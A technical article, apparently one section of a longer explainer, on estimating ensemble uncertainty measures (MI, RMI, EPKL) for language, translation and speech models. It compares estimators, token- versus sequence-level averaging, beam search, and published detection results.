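| Estimate | Average result (nats) | Standard deviation for one text |
|---|---|---|
| RMI, joint-sequence | 0.659 | 0.25 |
| MI, using only the member that wrote the text | 0.411 | 0.63 |
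| MI, reweighted over all members | 0.411 | 0.15 |
| EPKL, reweighted over all members | 1.070 | 0.40 |
| MI, shortcut | 0.554 | 0 |

The reweighted estimate of MI needs about an eighteenth as many texts as the estimate above it for the same precision. Instead of choosing a member at random, it averages exactly over the members given the text, a technique called Rao–Blackwellization, which can only lower the variance. The shortcut has no sampling error in this example, but its estimate is biased.

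Reweighting works well here because no ratio rₘ can exceed M. Each text's contribution to MI therefore lies between zero and log M. For five members, the standard deviation for one text is at most 0.80 nats, and the standard error for 100 texts is at most 0.08 nats, however long the texts are. RMI has no upper limit, so its standard error has no such guarantee.

Notin and colleagues needed the estimate for a system that searches for new molecules. Their network decodes points in a continuous space into strings of characters that describe molecules, but many points decode into strings that break the rules of the notation. They expected high MI at such points, so they excluded points whose MI was above a threshold. They compared their estimate with a version that, like the shortcut, adds up next-token terms. For arithmetic expressions of at most 19 characters, the two did about equally well: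 98 per cent of the strings were valid with reweighting and 96 per cent with the token-wise version, compared with 77 per cent when they ignored uncertainty. For molecules, whose strings can have up to 120 characters, the gap was wider:

| Search range | No uncertainty | Token-wise MI | Reweighted MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% valid | 21% | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 15 | 1% | 1% | 5% |

This supports the view that the token-wise version loses more information as texts get longer, although the share of valid molecules is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of an MI estimate. Notin and colleagues also found that the standard deviation of their estimate, relative to its mean, was two to ten times smaller than with uniform sampling from all possible strings. Almost none of those strings have appreciable probability, so uniform sampling was a weak baseline. Their models came from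 dropout, with new random patterns for scoring each text, so the model that generated a text was not necessarily among those that scored it, and p̄ was only an estimate. With a fixed ensemble, one can compute p̄ exactly for every text.

If the texts come instead from an ensemble that averages at every step, the ratio of a member's probability to the ensemble's is at most M for each token but can reach M to the power L for a text of L tokens. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target distribution to the sampling distribution. When the texts come from the average of whole-text distributions, the divergence from any member is at most log M, so the required number of texts is on the order of M at worst. In the example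 with 50 identical steps, the divergence from the confident member to an ensemble that averages at each step is 5.8 nats, which implies a few hundred texts. For 200 such steps, it is 23 nats, which implies more than ten billion texts.

RMI's advantage in sampling therefore depends on how the system generates its texts. RMI has the advantage for ensembles that average token by token, because their texts are a poor sample for estimating MI. If a single member generates each text, all three measures are estimated from the same texts and scores, and the MI estimate is steadier. RMI may still be more useful for long texts, because it keeps growing with the members' disagreement, while MI is close to log M for every input on which the members differ at all. MI approaches this limit because, after enough tokens, it is usually obvious which member generated the text.

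### Less noisy estimates of KL divergence

RMI is the mean of M KL divergences, each from the averaged prediction to one member, so better methods for estimating the KL divergence between two language models also apply to RMI. Amini and colleagues studied the two basic methods. One averages log [p(y)/q(y)] over texts sampled from p, as in a joint-sequence estimate. The other computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each step and sums them over the text, as in a chain-rule estimate. Both methods are unbiased, and the second never gives a negative estimate because each term in the sum is a KL divergence.

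The chain-rule estimate adds little computation. It sums over the vocabulary at each step, but the network's output layer already performs many operations for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues conclude that the running time grows in the same way for both methods. However, the chain-rule estimate requires the full next-token distributions of both models.

They tested the estimates on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, measuring its divergence from the original model. They generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. The divergence averaged 6.76 nats. With one text per estimate, the standard deviation over all prompts was 0.16 nats for the plain method and 0.11 for the chain-rule method. With ten texts, it was 0.05 and 0.03. Based on the one-text figures, the chain-rule method needs about half as many texts for the same precision.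 Schulman's correction did much worse, with an average of 6.28 nats and a standard deviation of 2.54. It is unbiased in theory, but the ratio q(y)/p(y) becomes very large for rare texts that were much more probable before fine-tuning.

The two methods also led to different results in reinforcement learning, where a penalty on the divergence keeps a model close to its starting point. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each method. Of the models with the best trade-offs between high reward and low divergence, 76 per cent were trained with the chain-rule estimate.

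The chain-rule estimate can have a higher variance than the plain one, although Amini and colleagues claimed to prove that it never does. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample and derives the exact condition under which the variance falls. The ten equally likely texts described earlier provide another. If a second model gives each of those texts a probability of 0.05, but starts with the common first token only 45 per cent of the time, the log ratio is log 2, or 0.693 nats, for all ten texts, so the plain estimate has no error. The chain-rule estimate is 0.453 nats for texts with the common start and 2.851 for the one with the rare start. Averaging over the next token reduces the variance of each step, but it can increase the variance of the sum if errors at different steps would have cancelled.

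Re and colleagues describe the chain-rule estimate as one member of a larger family. Each member assigns a value, called a potential, to every beginning of a text and averages the change in this value over all possible next tokens. The ideal potential, which is the expected final result given the beginning, would make the estimate exact. For entropy, the chain-rule estimate uses only the surprise of the tokens so far and leaves out the expected surprise of the rest. It therefore works poorly when the choice of token strongly affects how unpredictable the rest of the text is, as in the example with ten texts.

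Their remedy is to mix the two estimates. Both are right on average, so any fixed weighted combination is too:

mixed estimate = plain estimate − α × (plain estimate − chain-rule estimate)

This is the plain estimate when α = 0 and the chain-rule estimate when α = 1. The best α depends on how strongly the two vary together, and it never gives a higher variance than the plain estimate. In practice, α has to be estimated from the sampled texts. Re and colleagues estimate it by cross-fitting, where the α used for each part of the sample is computed from the other parts, which keeps the result unbiased.

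The counterexamples seem to matter little for real models. In tests of entropy, KL divergence and five other losses, simple potentials lowered the variance in every configuration, with an effect equivalent to having up to 17 times as many texts. When full next-token distributions are available, the chain-rule estimate of RMI is a sensible default, and the mixed estimate adds protection against the exceptions. The joint-sequence estimate remains the natural choice for judging one particular text.

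### Dividing by length

Long texts tend to have higher entropy than short ones because they contain more tokens. To compare uncertainty across lengths, Malinin and Gales divided the value for each text by its number of tokens before averaging. This improved nearly all of their detection results. If all texts have the same length, the division only changes the unit from nats per text to nats per token.

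If the lengths vary, it changes the quantity itself. Take a model that answers with a single token 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it starts with a different token and adds one of two equally likely tokens. The entropy of its texts is 0.394 nats and their mean length is 1.1 tokens, so the entropy per token is 0.359 nats. The joint-sequence estimate with division by each text's length converges to

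0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × (2.303 + 0.693)/2 = 0.245 nats

The corresponding chain-rule estimate uses the entropy of the first step, 0.325 nats, and that of the second, 0.693:

0.9 × 0.325 + 0.1 × (0.325 + 0.693)/2 = 0.343 nats

Dividing by length can give the two kinds of estimate different limits, although Malinin and Gales describe them as identical in the limit. The undivided values do have the same limit. The chain-rule estimate averages over all tokens that could have come next, including those that would have led to a longer or shorter text, and then divides the result by the length of the text that was actually sampled. Adding up the undivided values over all sampled texts and dividing once by the total number of tokens avoids the problem. Both estimates then converge to 0.359 nats, although long texts influence the result more than short ones.

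Dividing by length does not change the sign of RMI, since each text's contribution is non-negative before the division. The identity EPKL = MI + RMI also holds for the reweighted estimates, because it holds for each text separately. However, MI becomes hard to compare across lengths. The MI of a whole text is at most log M, so with five members it is at most 0.16 nats per token for texts of ten tokens and 0.016 for texts of a hundred. A low MI per token for a long text may reflect only this limit, which RMI per token does not have.

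## Averaging models by token or by sequence, and the use of beam search

Every measure that involves the averaged prediction depends on how one forms the average. For texts there are two ways. One can average the members' probabilities for the whole text, or average their next-token distributions at each step and multiply the results:

p̄_seq(y) = (1/M) Σₘ Πₗ pₘ(yₗ | cₗ)

p̄_tok(y) = Πₗ [(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(yₗ | cₗ)]

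As before, cₗ stands for the tokens before step l. Malinin and Gales call the first an expectation of products and the second a product of expectations. The two are equal for a text of one token but generally differ for longer texts.

### One writer, or a new one at every token

Sequence-level averaging assumes that a single model wrote the whole text, although nobody knows which one. The tokens so far are then evidence about the writer, and the next-token distribution takes this evidence into account:

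p̄_seq(yₗ | cₗ) = Σₘ vₘ pₘ(yₗ | cₗ), where vₘ = pₘ(cₗ) / Σₙ pₙ(cₗ)

Sequence-level averaging gives a member more weight for the next token if that member assigned a higher probability to the text so far. Token-level averaging keeps the weight of each of the M members at 1/M. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, prove that sampling from the token-level average is the same as picking a member at random for each token and sampling from that member alone. *TokUR* (2025), which obtains its models by slightly perturbing the weights of one network, lists as an explicit assumption that a new model is drawn for each token, and calls this "stepwise posterior sampling".

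Malinin and Gales acknowledge that only the sequence-level average is fully consistent with their measures for whole texts. They consider the token-level average more suitable for the uncertainty of a single token, which does not depend on where the earlier tokens came from. They also generated text with the token-level average because it gave marginally better translations and transcriptions.

The result of Fu and colleagues makes token-level sampling cheaper. Running one member per token was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running all of them. For five members and ten texts of 50 tokens, generation takes 500 passes instead of 2,500, and scoring the texts with all five members takes another 50. RMI is then no longer free, but the whole procedure takes far fewer passes. (Some passes do more work, because a member has to catch up on tokens that others wrote.)

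Token-level averaging can also take less computation when a system compares candidate texts with each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) studies a method that generates several candidates and picks the one most similar, on average, to the rest. Combining models at the sequence level multiplies the number of comparisons by the number of models. Token-level averaging avoids this, but it needs next-token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

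With real models, combining probabilities token by token can give very different results from combining the probabilities of whole texts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* shows this for products of probabilities rather than means. The paper multiplies GPT-2's probabilities under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". For 200 completions, the product of whole-text probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-2's probabilities under a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, while the token-by-token product had a correlation of only 0.09. The token-by-token product favoured openings such as "a", which suit both prompts, and so gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

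### The two-step example with token-level averaging

In the two-step example, each member gives either A or B a probability of 0.9 as the first token. It then gives C a probability of 0.9 after that token and 0.5 after the other. The token-level average gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and C a probability of 0.7 after either of them.

| Quantity (nats, except the first two rows) | Sequence-level average | Token-level average |
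|---|---|---|
| Probability of AC, and of BC | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Probability of AD, and of BD | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.098 | 1.304 |
| RMI | 0.659 | 0.629 |
| Total of the averaged-model measure | 1.757 | 1.933 |
| Mean KL divergence from the members to the average | 0.411 | 0.481 |
| Entropy of the average minus mean entropy of the members | 0.411 | 0.617 |
| Next-token MI added up along the text, from entropies | 0.264 | 0.470 |
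| Next-token MI added up along the text, from divergences | 0.554 | 0.470 |

Each member ends 86 per cent of its texts with C, and so does the sequence-level average. The token-level average ends only 70 per cent of its texts with C, because after A it gives half the weight to member 2, which rarely starts a text with A.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* proves that texts sampled from an equally weighted sequence-level average are right exactly as often as the members are on average, and uses this to explain the weak results of token-level methods. The proof does not cover token-level methods, whose accuracy can be lower or higher than the members' average. If texts ending in C are the right ones, the token-level average is right less often than either member. If each member instead gave C a probability of 0.5 after its more probable token and 0.9 after the other,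 the members would be right 54 per cent of the time and the token-level average 70 per cent.

### Which identities survive

A cross-entropy splits into an entropy and a divergence for any distribution, including the one that generates the texts. The total of 1.933 nats is the entropy of the token-level average (1.304) plus its RMI (0.629). One can estimate all three from texts that the ensemble generates token by token.

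The identity EPKL = MI + RMI no longer holds when the models are averaged by token. EPKL compares the members only with each other, so it remains 1.070 nats, but the MI of 0.411 and the token-level RMI of 0.629 add up to 1.040. The proof of the identity used the fact that p̄(y) is the mean of the members' probabilities for y, which is true of p̄_seq but not of p̄_tok. For the same reason, the total for the averaged-model measures no longer equals the pairwise total, which is still 1.757 nats.

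The more general identity from which that relation came does still hold, because it applies to any reference distribution. With the token-level average as the reference, it becomes

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ || p̄_tok) = MI + KL(p̄_seq || p̄_tok)

The members' mean divergence to the token-level average overstates MI by the divergence between the sequence-level and token-level averages. In the example, the mean divergence is 0.481, MI is 0.411, and the excess is 0.070.

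The discrepancies are small here but grow with length. In the earlier example with 50 identical steps, one member always gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. EPKL is 10.99 nats and MI is 0.69. RMI is about 10.3 nats for the sequence-level average and 5.9 for the token-level one, so MI and the token-level RMI add up to 6.6, well below EPKL. The entropies also differ, at 26.1 nats for the sequence-level average and 30.5 for the token-level one. The sequence-level entropy can exceed the members' mean entropy by at most log M, whereas the gap between the token-level entropy and that mean can grow with every step.

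At any single step, the token-level average is a true mean of the members' predictions, so all the identities hold. They also hold for sums along a text, provided every term uses the same prefixes. In the two-step example, the chain-rule values of MI (0.470 nats) and RMI (0.629 nats) add up to that of EPKL (1.099 nats). Of the three, only the RMI value equals the corresponding measure for whole texts.

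Mixing the two averages also causes errors. Malinin and Gales note that one can calculate every measure with either average, whichever one generated the text. But if the token-level average generates the texts and one calculates RMI from the sequence-level probabilities, the result in the example converges to 0.544 nats, which is not the RMI of either average.

### Why reweighting breaks down

Reweighting is unreliable for token-level texts because the upper limit on their probability ratios is M^L instead of M. In the two-step example, member 1's ratio for AC is 0.81/0.35 = 2.31, which already exceeds M = 2.

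Weighting each token-level text by p̄_seq(y)/p̄_tok(y) lets the texts serve as a sample from the sequence-level average. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of direct draws by dividing the number of texts by the mean squared weight. In the example with 50 identical steps, the mean squared weight is about 3,055, so about 3,000 token-level texts are equivalent to one text drawn from the sequence-level average.

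*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* reduces this problem by correcting the sample during generation. Its algorithm extends several partial texts in parallel, updates their weights after each token, and replaces those with low weights with copies of those with higher weights. The sample converges to the sequence-level distribution as the number of partial texts grows. With ten, the algorithm took roughly twice as long as ordinary token-level combination. The method is useful for products and other combinations that are hard to sample from. It is unnecessary for a plain mean, because generating the whole text with one randomly chosen member gives an exact sample.

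### Negative values of mutual information

The sequence-level average creates a different problem for the chain-rule version of MI, because the difference between the entropies at a single step can be negative. At the second step of the example it was −0.104 nats, because the averaged prediction favours member 1 after A while the mean entropy still weights both members equally.

In longer texts the mismatch can affect almost every step. In the 50-step example, the most likely text is the first token repeated 50 times. After about ten tokens, nearly all the weight is on the confident member, so the averaged prediction is nearly the same as that member's. Each further step then contributes 0.325 − 0.509 = −0.184 nats, although the members' predictions differ as much as they did at the start. With token-level averaging, every step contributes 0.102 nats.

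This may explain why the sequence-level version of MI did badly in the tests by Malinin and Gales, who did not determine why token-level averaging gave more robust uncertainty scores. The explanation is inferred from their formulas, but their results for EPKL support it. EPKL is a mean divergence between pairs of members and does not involve an averaged prediction, so it should be the same under both kinds of averaging. Yet for detecting French input to an English–German system, its AUROC was 0.687 with the token-level average and 0.449 with the sequence-level one, for the same single translation of each sentence. A formula in their appendix would produce such a difference. They write next-token EPKL as a cross-entropy from the averaged prediction to the members, minus the members' mean entropy, which is correct only when the average weights the members equally. At the second step of the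 example, this formula gives 0.044 nats with the sequence-level average instead of 0.220. They write MI as a difference of entropies in the same way.

### Beam search instead of sampling

Translation and speech recognition systems usually search for one good output instead of sampling at random. Beam search keeps a fixed number B of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the B most probable results, until it has B different complete texts. To avoid extra computation, Malinin and Gales used the texts in the beam instead of a random sample, with a beam of 5 for translation and 20 for speech.

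Since each text appears only once in the beam, however probable it is, an unweighted mean would count unlikely texts too heavily. Malinin and Gales therefore weight text b by

π_b = p̄(y_b)^(1/T) / Σₖ p̄(yₖ)^(1/T)

The sum is over the texts in the beam. The entropy estimate is the weighted mean of the texts' surprises, each divided by the text's length. The estimates of the other measures use the same weights.

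T is a temperature. At T = 1, the weights are proportional to the probabilities, and a higher T makes the weights more equal. If the log-probabilities of two texts are −10 and −13, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05 at T = 1, and 0.57 and 0.43 at T = 10. This temperature does not affect which texts the search finds or how surprising they are. Malinin and Gales chose T = 10 for detecting unfamiliar input to translation systems and T = 1 for speech.

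At any temperature T other than 1, the weighted mean does not estimate the entropy, even if the beam holds every possible text. In the two-step example, with all four texts in the beam and the token-level average, T = 1 gives the correct entropy of 1.304 nats (before dividing by length). T = 10 gives 1.456 nats, which is more than the maximum of 1.386 for any distribution over four texts. Values computed at other temperatures can be useful for ranking inputs, but they do not measure uncertainty in nats.

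### Why a list of likely texts is not a sample

Malinin and Gales describe beam search as a form of importance sampling, but importance sampling requires that every text with positive probability has some chance of appearing, and that this chance is known. Beam search returns the same list every time, so texts outside it have no chance of appearing, and repeating the search and averaging the results cannot remove the error. The estimate converges only if the beam widens until it covers practically all of the probability, which is infeasible for long texts. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) states that ordinary beam search "cannot be used to construct statistical estimators".

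*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) gives the error at T = 1 as 1 − m times the difference between the average inside the beam and the average outside it, where m is the total probability of the texts in the beam. In the two-step example, a beam of two holds AC and BC, so m = 0.7. The average surprise is 1.050 nats inside the beam and 1.897 outside, so the estimate of the entropy is too low by 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.254 nats. Two random texts would have a typical error of 0.275 nats, slightly more than the beam's.

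Fadeeva and colleagues use this comparison to defend beam search for short answers, where random sampling often returns the same answer several times. For any score between 0 and 1, they prove that a beam of ten texts is more accurate than ten random texts if the beam's texts together hold more than 84.2 per cent of the probability. With Gemma 3 4B, 22.7 per cent of 2,000 trivia questions met this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and beam search also did better overall in their experiments. The threshold does not apply to entropy, because surprise has no upper limit.

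For long texts the error can be large. In the example with 50 identical steps and token-level averaging, the five most likely texts together have a probability of about 5 in 100 million. Using only these texts gives an entropy of 18.4 nats instead of 30.5, and a joint-sequence estimate of RMI of 2.3 nats instead of 5.9. The chain-rule estimates are exact in this example because they use the full distribution at each step, and that distribution doesn't depend on the earlier tokens. In real text it does, and beam search supplies only likely sequences of earlier tokens.

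Kool and colleagues' stochastic beam search draws a random sample of distinct texts. It adds random noise to the log-probability of each partial text and keeps the partial texts with the highest totals. Each partial text passes its noise on to its continuations, and drawing the noise from a Gumbel distribution ensures that the result is a sample without replacement. Weights then correct for the way the texts were chosen. If the weights are divided by their sum, the estimate is slightly biased for a small sample but converges to the right value as the sample grows. In tests on three sentences with a translation model, the method estimated entropy with much lower variance than ordinary sampling when the model's own temperature was below 0.5, and with about the same variance at 0.5. The computation grows in proportion to the number of texts and their length.

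### A beam with one text

If the beam holds one text, its weight is 1 at any temperature. The joint-sequence estimate of entropy becomes

−(1/L) log p̄(y)

This is the length-normalised negative log-likelihood of the text, and its exponential is the text's perplexity. For AC and the token-level average, it is 0.525 nats per token. For RMI, the mean of log [p̄(y)/pₘ(y)] over the members, divided by length, is 0.277 nats per token. The chain-rule estimate of entropy becomes the mean next-token entropy along the text, which is 0.652 nats.

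The first of these values depends only on the probability and length of the text the system found. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.5. The surprise of that answer is 0.693 nats, however the remaining probability is distributed. The entropy is also 0.693 nats if the other half goes to a single alternative, but it rises to 2.996 nats if that half is spread evenly over a hundred. Researchers also use the probability of the most likely text as an uncertainty measure in its own right, rather than as a poor estimate of entropy.

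## Results in machine translation and speech recognition

Malinin and Gales tested how well the measures find bad translations and transcripts, and how well they detect inputs unlike the training data. Total uncertainty worked best for finding errors, while RMI worked best for detecting when a translation system was given text in the wrong language. Part of RMI's advantage came from how Malinin and Gales estimated it.

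### The systems and their accuracy

The translation experiments used an ensemble of ten networks for each language pair, all with the standard Transformer-big design. The English–German networks were trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English–French networks on 40.8 million. Both were tested on newstest14, a set of 3,003 news sentences. The speech recognition experiments used an ensemble of six networks trained on LibriSpeech, which contains 960 hours of people reading books aloud and has a clean and a noisier test set. The networks in each ensemble differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

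The table compares the two ways of averaging. Higher BLEU scores are better. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript, so lower is better.

| Test | Single models, mean | Token-level average | Sequence-level average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 28.8 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| English–French, BLEU | 45.4 | 46.5 | 46.3 |
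| LibriSpeech clean, word error rate | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| LibriSpeech noisier, word error rate | 14.7 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| AMI meeting recordings, word error rate | 78.7 | 50.4 | 53.4 |

Malinin and Gales suggest that token-level averaging suits beam search, which chooses token by token. This cannot be the whole explanation, because token-level averaging also gave higher probabilities to the reference texts, and scoring them involves no search. On the noisier speech, the mean surprise was 0.48 nats per token with token-level averaging and 0.58 with sequence-level averaging.

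Another reason is that the token-level average can give a text a higher probability than any member does, if different members predict different tokens well, while the sequence-level average never can. Suppose a text has two tokens, and one member gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both members and the sequence-level average give the text a probability of 0.09, but the token-level average gives it 0.25.

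### The prediction rejection ratio

To test error detection, Malinin and Gales sorted the outputs from most to least uncertain and replaced them one by one with the correct text. A good uncertainty score puts the worst outputs first, so the average error falls quickly. The prediction rejection ratio is the score's improvement over a random order divided by the improvement a perfect order would give.

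For example, suppose four transcripts have word error rates of 40, 20, 0 and 0 per cent, with a mean of 15. Correcting them in the perfect order, worst first, lowers the mean to 5 and then to 0. Correcting them in random order lowers it on average to 11.25, 7.5, 3.75 and then 0. If the uncertainty score ranks the 20 per cent transcript first and the 40 per cent transcript second, the mean falls to 10 and then to 0. The gaps between the means for the random and perfect orders add up to 17.5, and those between the random order and the score's order add up to 12.5, so the ratio is 12.5/17.5, or 0.71.

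The ratio is 1 for a perfect order, 0 on average for a random one, and negative when the uncertainty score tends to put good outputs first. Unlike AUROC, the ratio depends on how bad each output is, so it does not require a cut-off between right and wrong translations.

### Finding bad translations and transcripts

The table gives the prediction rejection ratios for the single best text from beam search, with token-level averaging:

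| Score | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech noisier | AMI meetings | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, joint-sequence | 0.659 | 0.717 | 0.668 | 0.458 | 0.390 |
| Entropy, chain-rule | 0.612 | 0.688 | 0.572 | 0.281 | 0.259 |
| MI, chain-rule | 0.590 | 0.674 | 0.542 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| EPKL, chain-rule | 0.572 | 0.642 | 0.518 | 0.263 | 0.293 |
| RMI, chain-rule | 0.565 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.256 | 0.288 |
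| RMI, joint-sequence | 0.610 | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.289 | 0.324 |

The joint-sequence estimate of total uncertainty was the best score for detecting errors on all five test sets. When computed from a single text, it is the average negative log-probability per token. An output can be wrong because the models disagree or because the input is noisy or ambiguous for all of them. Epistemic measures capture only the disagreement, so they miss errors made when the models are all similarly uncertain.

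The chain-rule estimate of entropy also counts tokens that the system could have produced but did not. In translation, several words may fit equally well, which raises the entropy even when the chosen word is correct. Speech usually has only one correct transcript, so the gap between the two estimates is much smaller on LibriSpeech than in translation.

Malinin and Gales conclude that joint-sequence RMI was the best epistemic measure, and it was on every test set except the noisier LibriSpeech recordings, where MI did better. RMI leads only with the joint-sequence estimate, which concentrates on the tokens in the output. When all three epistemic measures use the chain-rule estimate along the same text, MI comes first and RMI last on every test set. Malinin and Gales did not test a joint-sequence estimate of MI, so the table does not show that RMI is the better quantity for this task.

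Results for individual words follow the same pattern. Malinin and Gales measured them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which for a random score equals the share of tokens that are wrong. On the noisier LibriSpeech recordings, where that share was 0.102, the surprise of the generated token scored 0.433 and the entropy 0.424. RMI scored 0.361 over the full next-token distribution and 0.415 for the generated token alone, slightly above MI's 0.409. They did not run this test on translations, because a valid change in word order can make correct words look like errors.

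### Foreign input and the copying failure

For the other task, the researchers mixed newstest14 with four kinds of unfamiliar input to the English–German system: transcripts of spoken English, news sentences with their tokens shuffled, and the French and German versions of the news sentences. The table gives AUROC values for five beam texts, with token-level averaging and a weighting temperature of 10:

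| Score | Transcribed speech | Shuffled tokens | French input | German input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, chain-rule | 0.660 | 0.829 | 0.271 | 0.408 |
| Entropy, joint-sequence | 0.741 | 0.827 | 0.217 | 0.349 |
| MI, chain-rule | 0.732 | 0.967 | 0.652 | 0.761 |
| EPKL, chain-rule | 0.729 | 0.969 | 0.712 | 0.799 |
| RMI, chain-rule | 0.726 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 0.821 |
| RMI, joint-sequence | 0.750 | 0.965 | 0.796 | 0.892 |

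Total uncertainty did worse than chance at detecting foreign input. The system often copied the French or German words into its output with high confidence, so these sentences tended to receive lower uncertainty scores than ordinary English ones. The epistemic measures were less affected because the ensemble members' predictions still differed more on copied text than on ordinary translations.

The English–French system had the same problem, and German, the third language, was much harder to detect there. Joint-sequence RMI fell from 0.948 for French input to 0.678 for German input, and MI fell from 0.881 to 0.389, which is worse than chance. Malinin and Gales suggest that the model copies input in an unfamiliar language so strongly that this affects even the epistemic measures.

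A test in which the models scored preselected output texts instead of generating their own confirmed the role of copying. When the output was the English version of the German input, every measure with token-level averaging had an AUROC of at least 0.98. When the output was an exact copy of the input, the AUROC of the joint-sequence entropy fell to 0.113. The measures can therefore identify unusual input when the models have to score something other than a copy of it.

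In speech recognition, the choice of measure made little difference. For the noisier LibriSpeech recordings, the AUROC was between 0.761 and 0.770 for all six scores in the table above. For AMI meetings it ranged from 0.948 to 0.979, and joint-sequence entropy did best. For French speech it was at least 0.997 for all six. A speech recognizer cannot copy its input, and besides the words, the audio carries information about the speaker, background noise and recording conditions. Speech also has little inherent ambiguity, so high total uncertainty alone is a good sign of unfamiliar input.

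### Better quantity or better estimate

For German input, joint-sequence RMI scores 0.131 higher than MI, but these scores differ in both the quantity and the type of estimate. The chain-rule scores are a fairer comparison because they use the same texts and the same next-token distributions. With the chain rule, RMI scores 0.060 higher than MI for German and 0.096 higher for French, which is evidence that next-token RMI is a better quantity for detecting copied foreign text. For the other two kinds of input, the three chain-rule scores are almost equal.

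This may be because copying makes most members very confident. Suppose nine of ten members give all tokens other than the copied one a total probability of one in a million, while the tenth gives one of those tokens a probability of 0.1. MI is then 0.023 nats and RMI is 0.081 nats. Sampling from the averaged prediction produces that token about once in a hundred draws, and RMI includes its very large surprise under the nine confident members.

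The rest of the lead, 0.071 for German and 0.048 for French, comes from replacing the chain-rule estimate of RMI with the joint-sequence one. This gain depends on the other texts in the beam. With only the best text, joint-sequence RMI scored 0.760 for German input, below the 0.801 of chain-rule RMI. On exact copies, it fell to 0.410, compared with 0.671 for the chain-rule estimate. All members assign high probability to the copied tokens, so their probabilities differ little. The other texts in the beam must differ from the best one somewhere, and the members may assign very different probabilities to the tokens that differ.

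Malinin and Gales used beam search instead of random samples and estimated MI with the shortcut, so none of these comparisons tests the theoretical argument for RMI, which is that its estimate converges to the right value. A direct test would compare each estimate with a value from a very large sample, or at least include the reweighted estimate of MI for texts that single members generated.

Switching to sequence-level averaging lowered MI for German input from 0.761 to 0.419 but barely changed joint-sequence RMI (0.892 to 0.888). Much of MI's apparent weakness in that setting probably comes from the formula discussed in the previous section.

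### Simpler measures of disagreement

Earlier researchers had used simpler scores for the disagreement between translation models. One is the variance across members of a text's probability or log-probability. Another, cross-BLEU, lets every member produce its own translation and measures how little the translations overlap. Malinin and Gales extended the variance scores to all the texts in the beam and tested them with and without an adjustment for length:

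| Score | Transcribed speech | Shuffled tokens | French input | German input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMI, joint-sequence | 0.750 | 0.965 | 0.796 | 0.892 |
| Variance of probability, adjusted for length | 0.686 | 0.887 | 0.777 | 0.900 |
| Variance of log-probability, adjusted for length | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.722 | 0.862 |
| Variance of log-probability, unadjusted | 0.665 | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.860 |
| Cross-BLEU | 0.651 | 0.808 | 0.468 | 0.361 |

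RMI gives the most consistent results, but a variance score does better on both foreign languages. The difference is tiny for German and large for French, though the French comparison is uneven because only RMI is divided by length. Without that division, joint-sequence RMI for French rises from 0.796 to 0.877, still slightly below the variance score's 0.894. Malinin and Gales suggest that a long copied sentence is likely to contain a few tokens on which copying fails and the ensemble members disagree, and that dividing by length hides their effect.

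Cross-BLEU fails on foreign input because members that all copy the same sentence produce the same text, even though their probabilities disagree. It also requires a separate search with every member.

### What limits the results

The weighting temperature of 10 has no theoretical basis. Malinin and Gales used it because it improved detection in translation, especially for joint-sequence RMI, but values above 1 worsened the results for speech recognition. They suggest that the tasks differ because translation has several good outputs and speech recognition only one, but they did not establish this. Choosing the temperature for a new system would require examples of unfamiliar input, which might not resemble what the system later receives.

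BLEU is also only an approximate measure of translation quality. It gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference, so an uncertainty measure is penalised for correctly assigning that translation low uncertainty. This is one reason the prediction rejection ratios are lower for translation than for speech. Malinin and Gales recommend comparing uncertainty with human judgements of quality, which costs more.

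Ensembles also require a lot of computation. A speech model took eight days to train on eight GPUs. The gains in accuracy levelled off at four to six translation models or two to three speech models. An ensemble can instead be formed from ten versions of one translation model, saved during the last ten passes through the training data. This avoids most of the training but doesn't reduce the computation for each prediction. With this ensemble, joint-sequence RMI had an AUROC of 0.823 for German input, compared with 0.892 for the full ensemble, and 0.732 for French, compared with 0.796. On transcribed speech, it matched the full ensemble at 0.750.

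### Later tests with translation models

The closest later test reached less favourable results for RMI. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, fine-tuned five copies of mBART, a pretrained multilingual network, for each of two language pairs. Their English–German models also copied French sentences word for word. The table gives some of their AUROC values for French input:

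| Score | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, joint-sequence, token-level average | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| RMI, joint-sequence, token-level average | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| MI, EPKL and RMI, chain-rule, token-level average | 0.58 each | 0.65 each |
| MI, chain-rule, sequence-level average | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| RMI, chain-rule, sequence-level average | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance, encoder | 0.92 | 0.74 |

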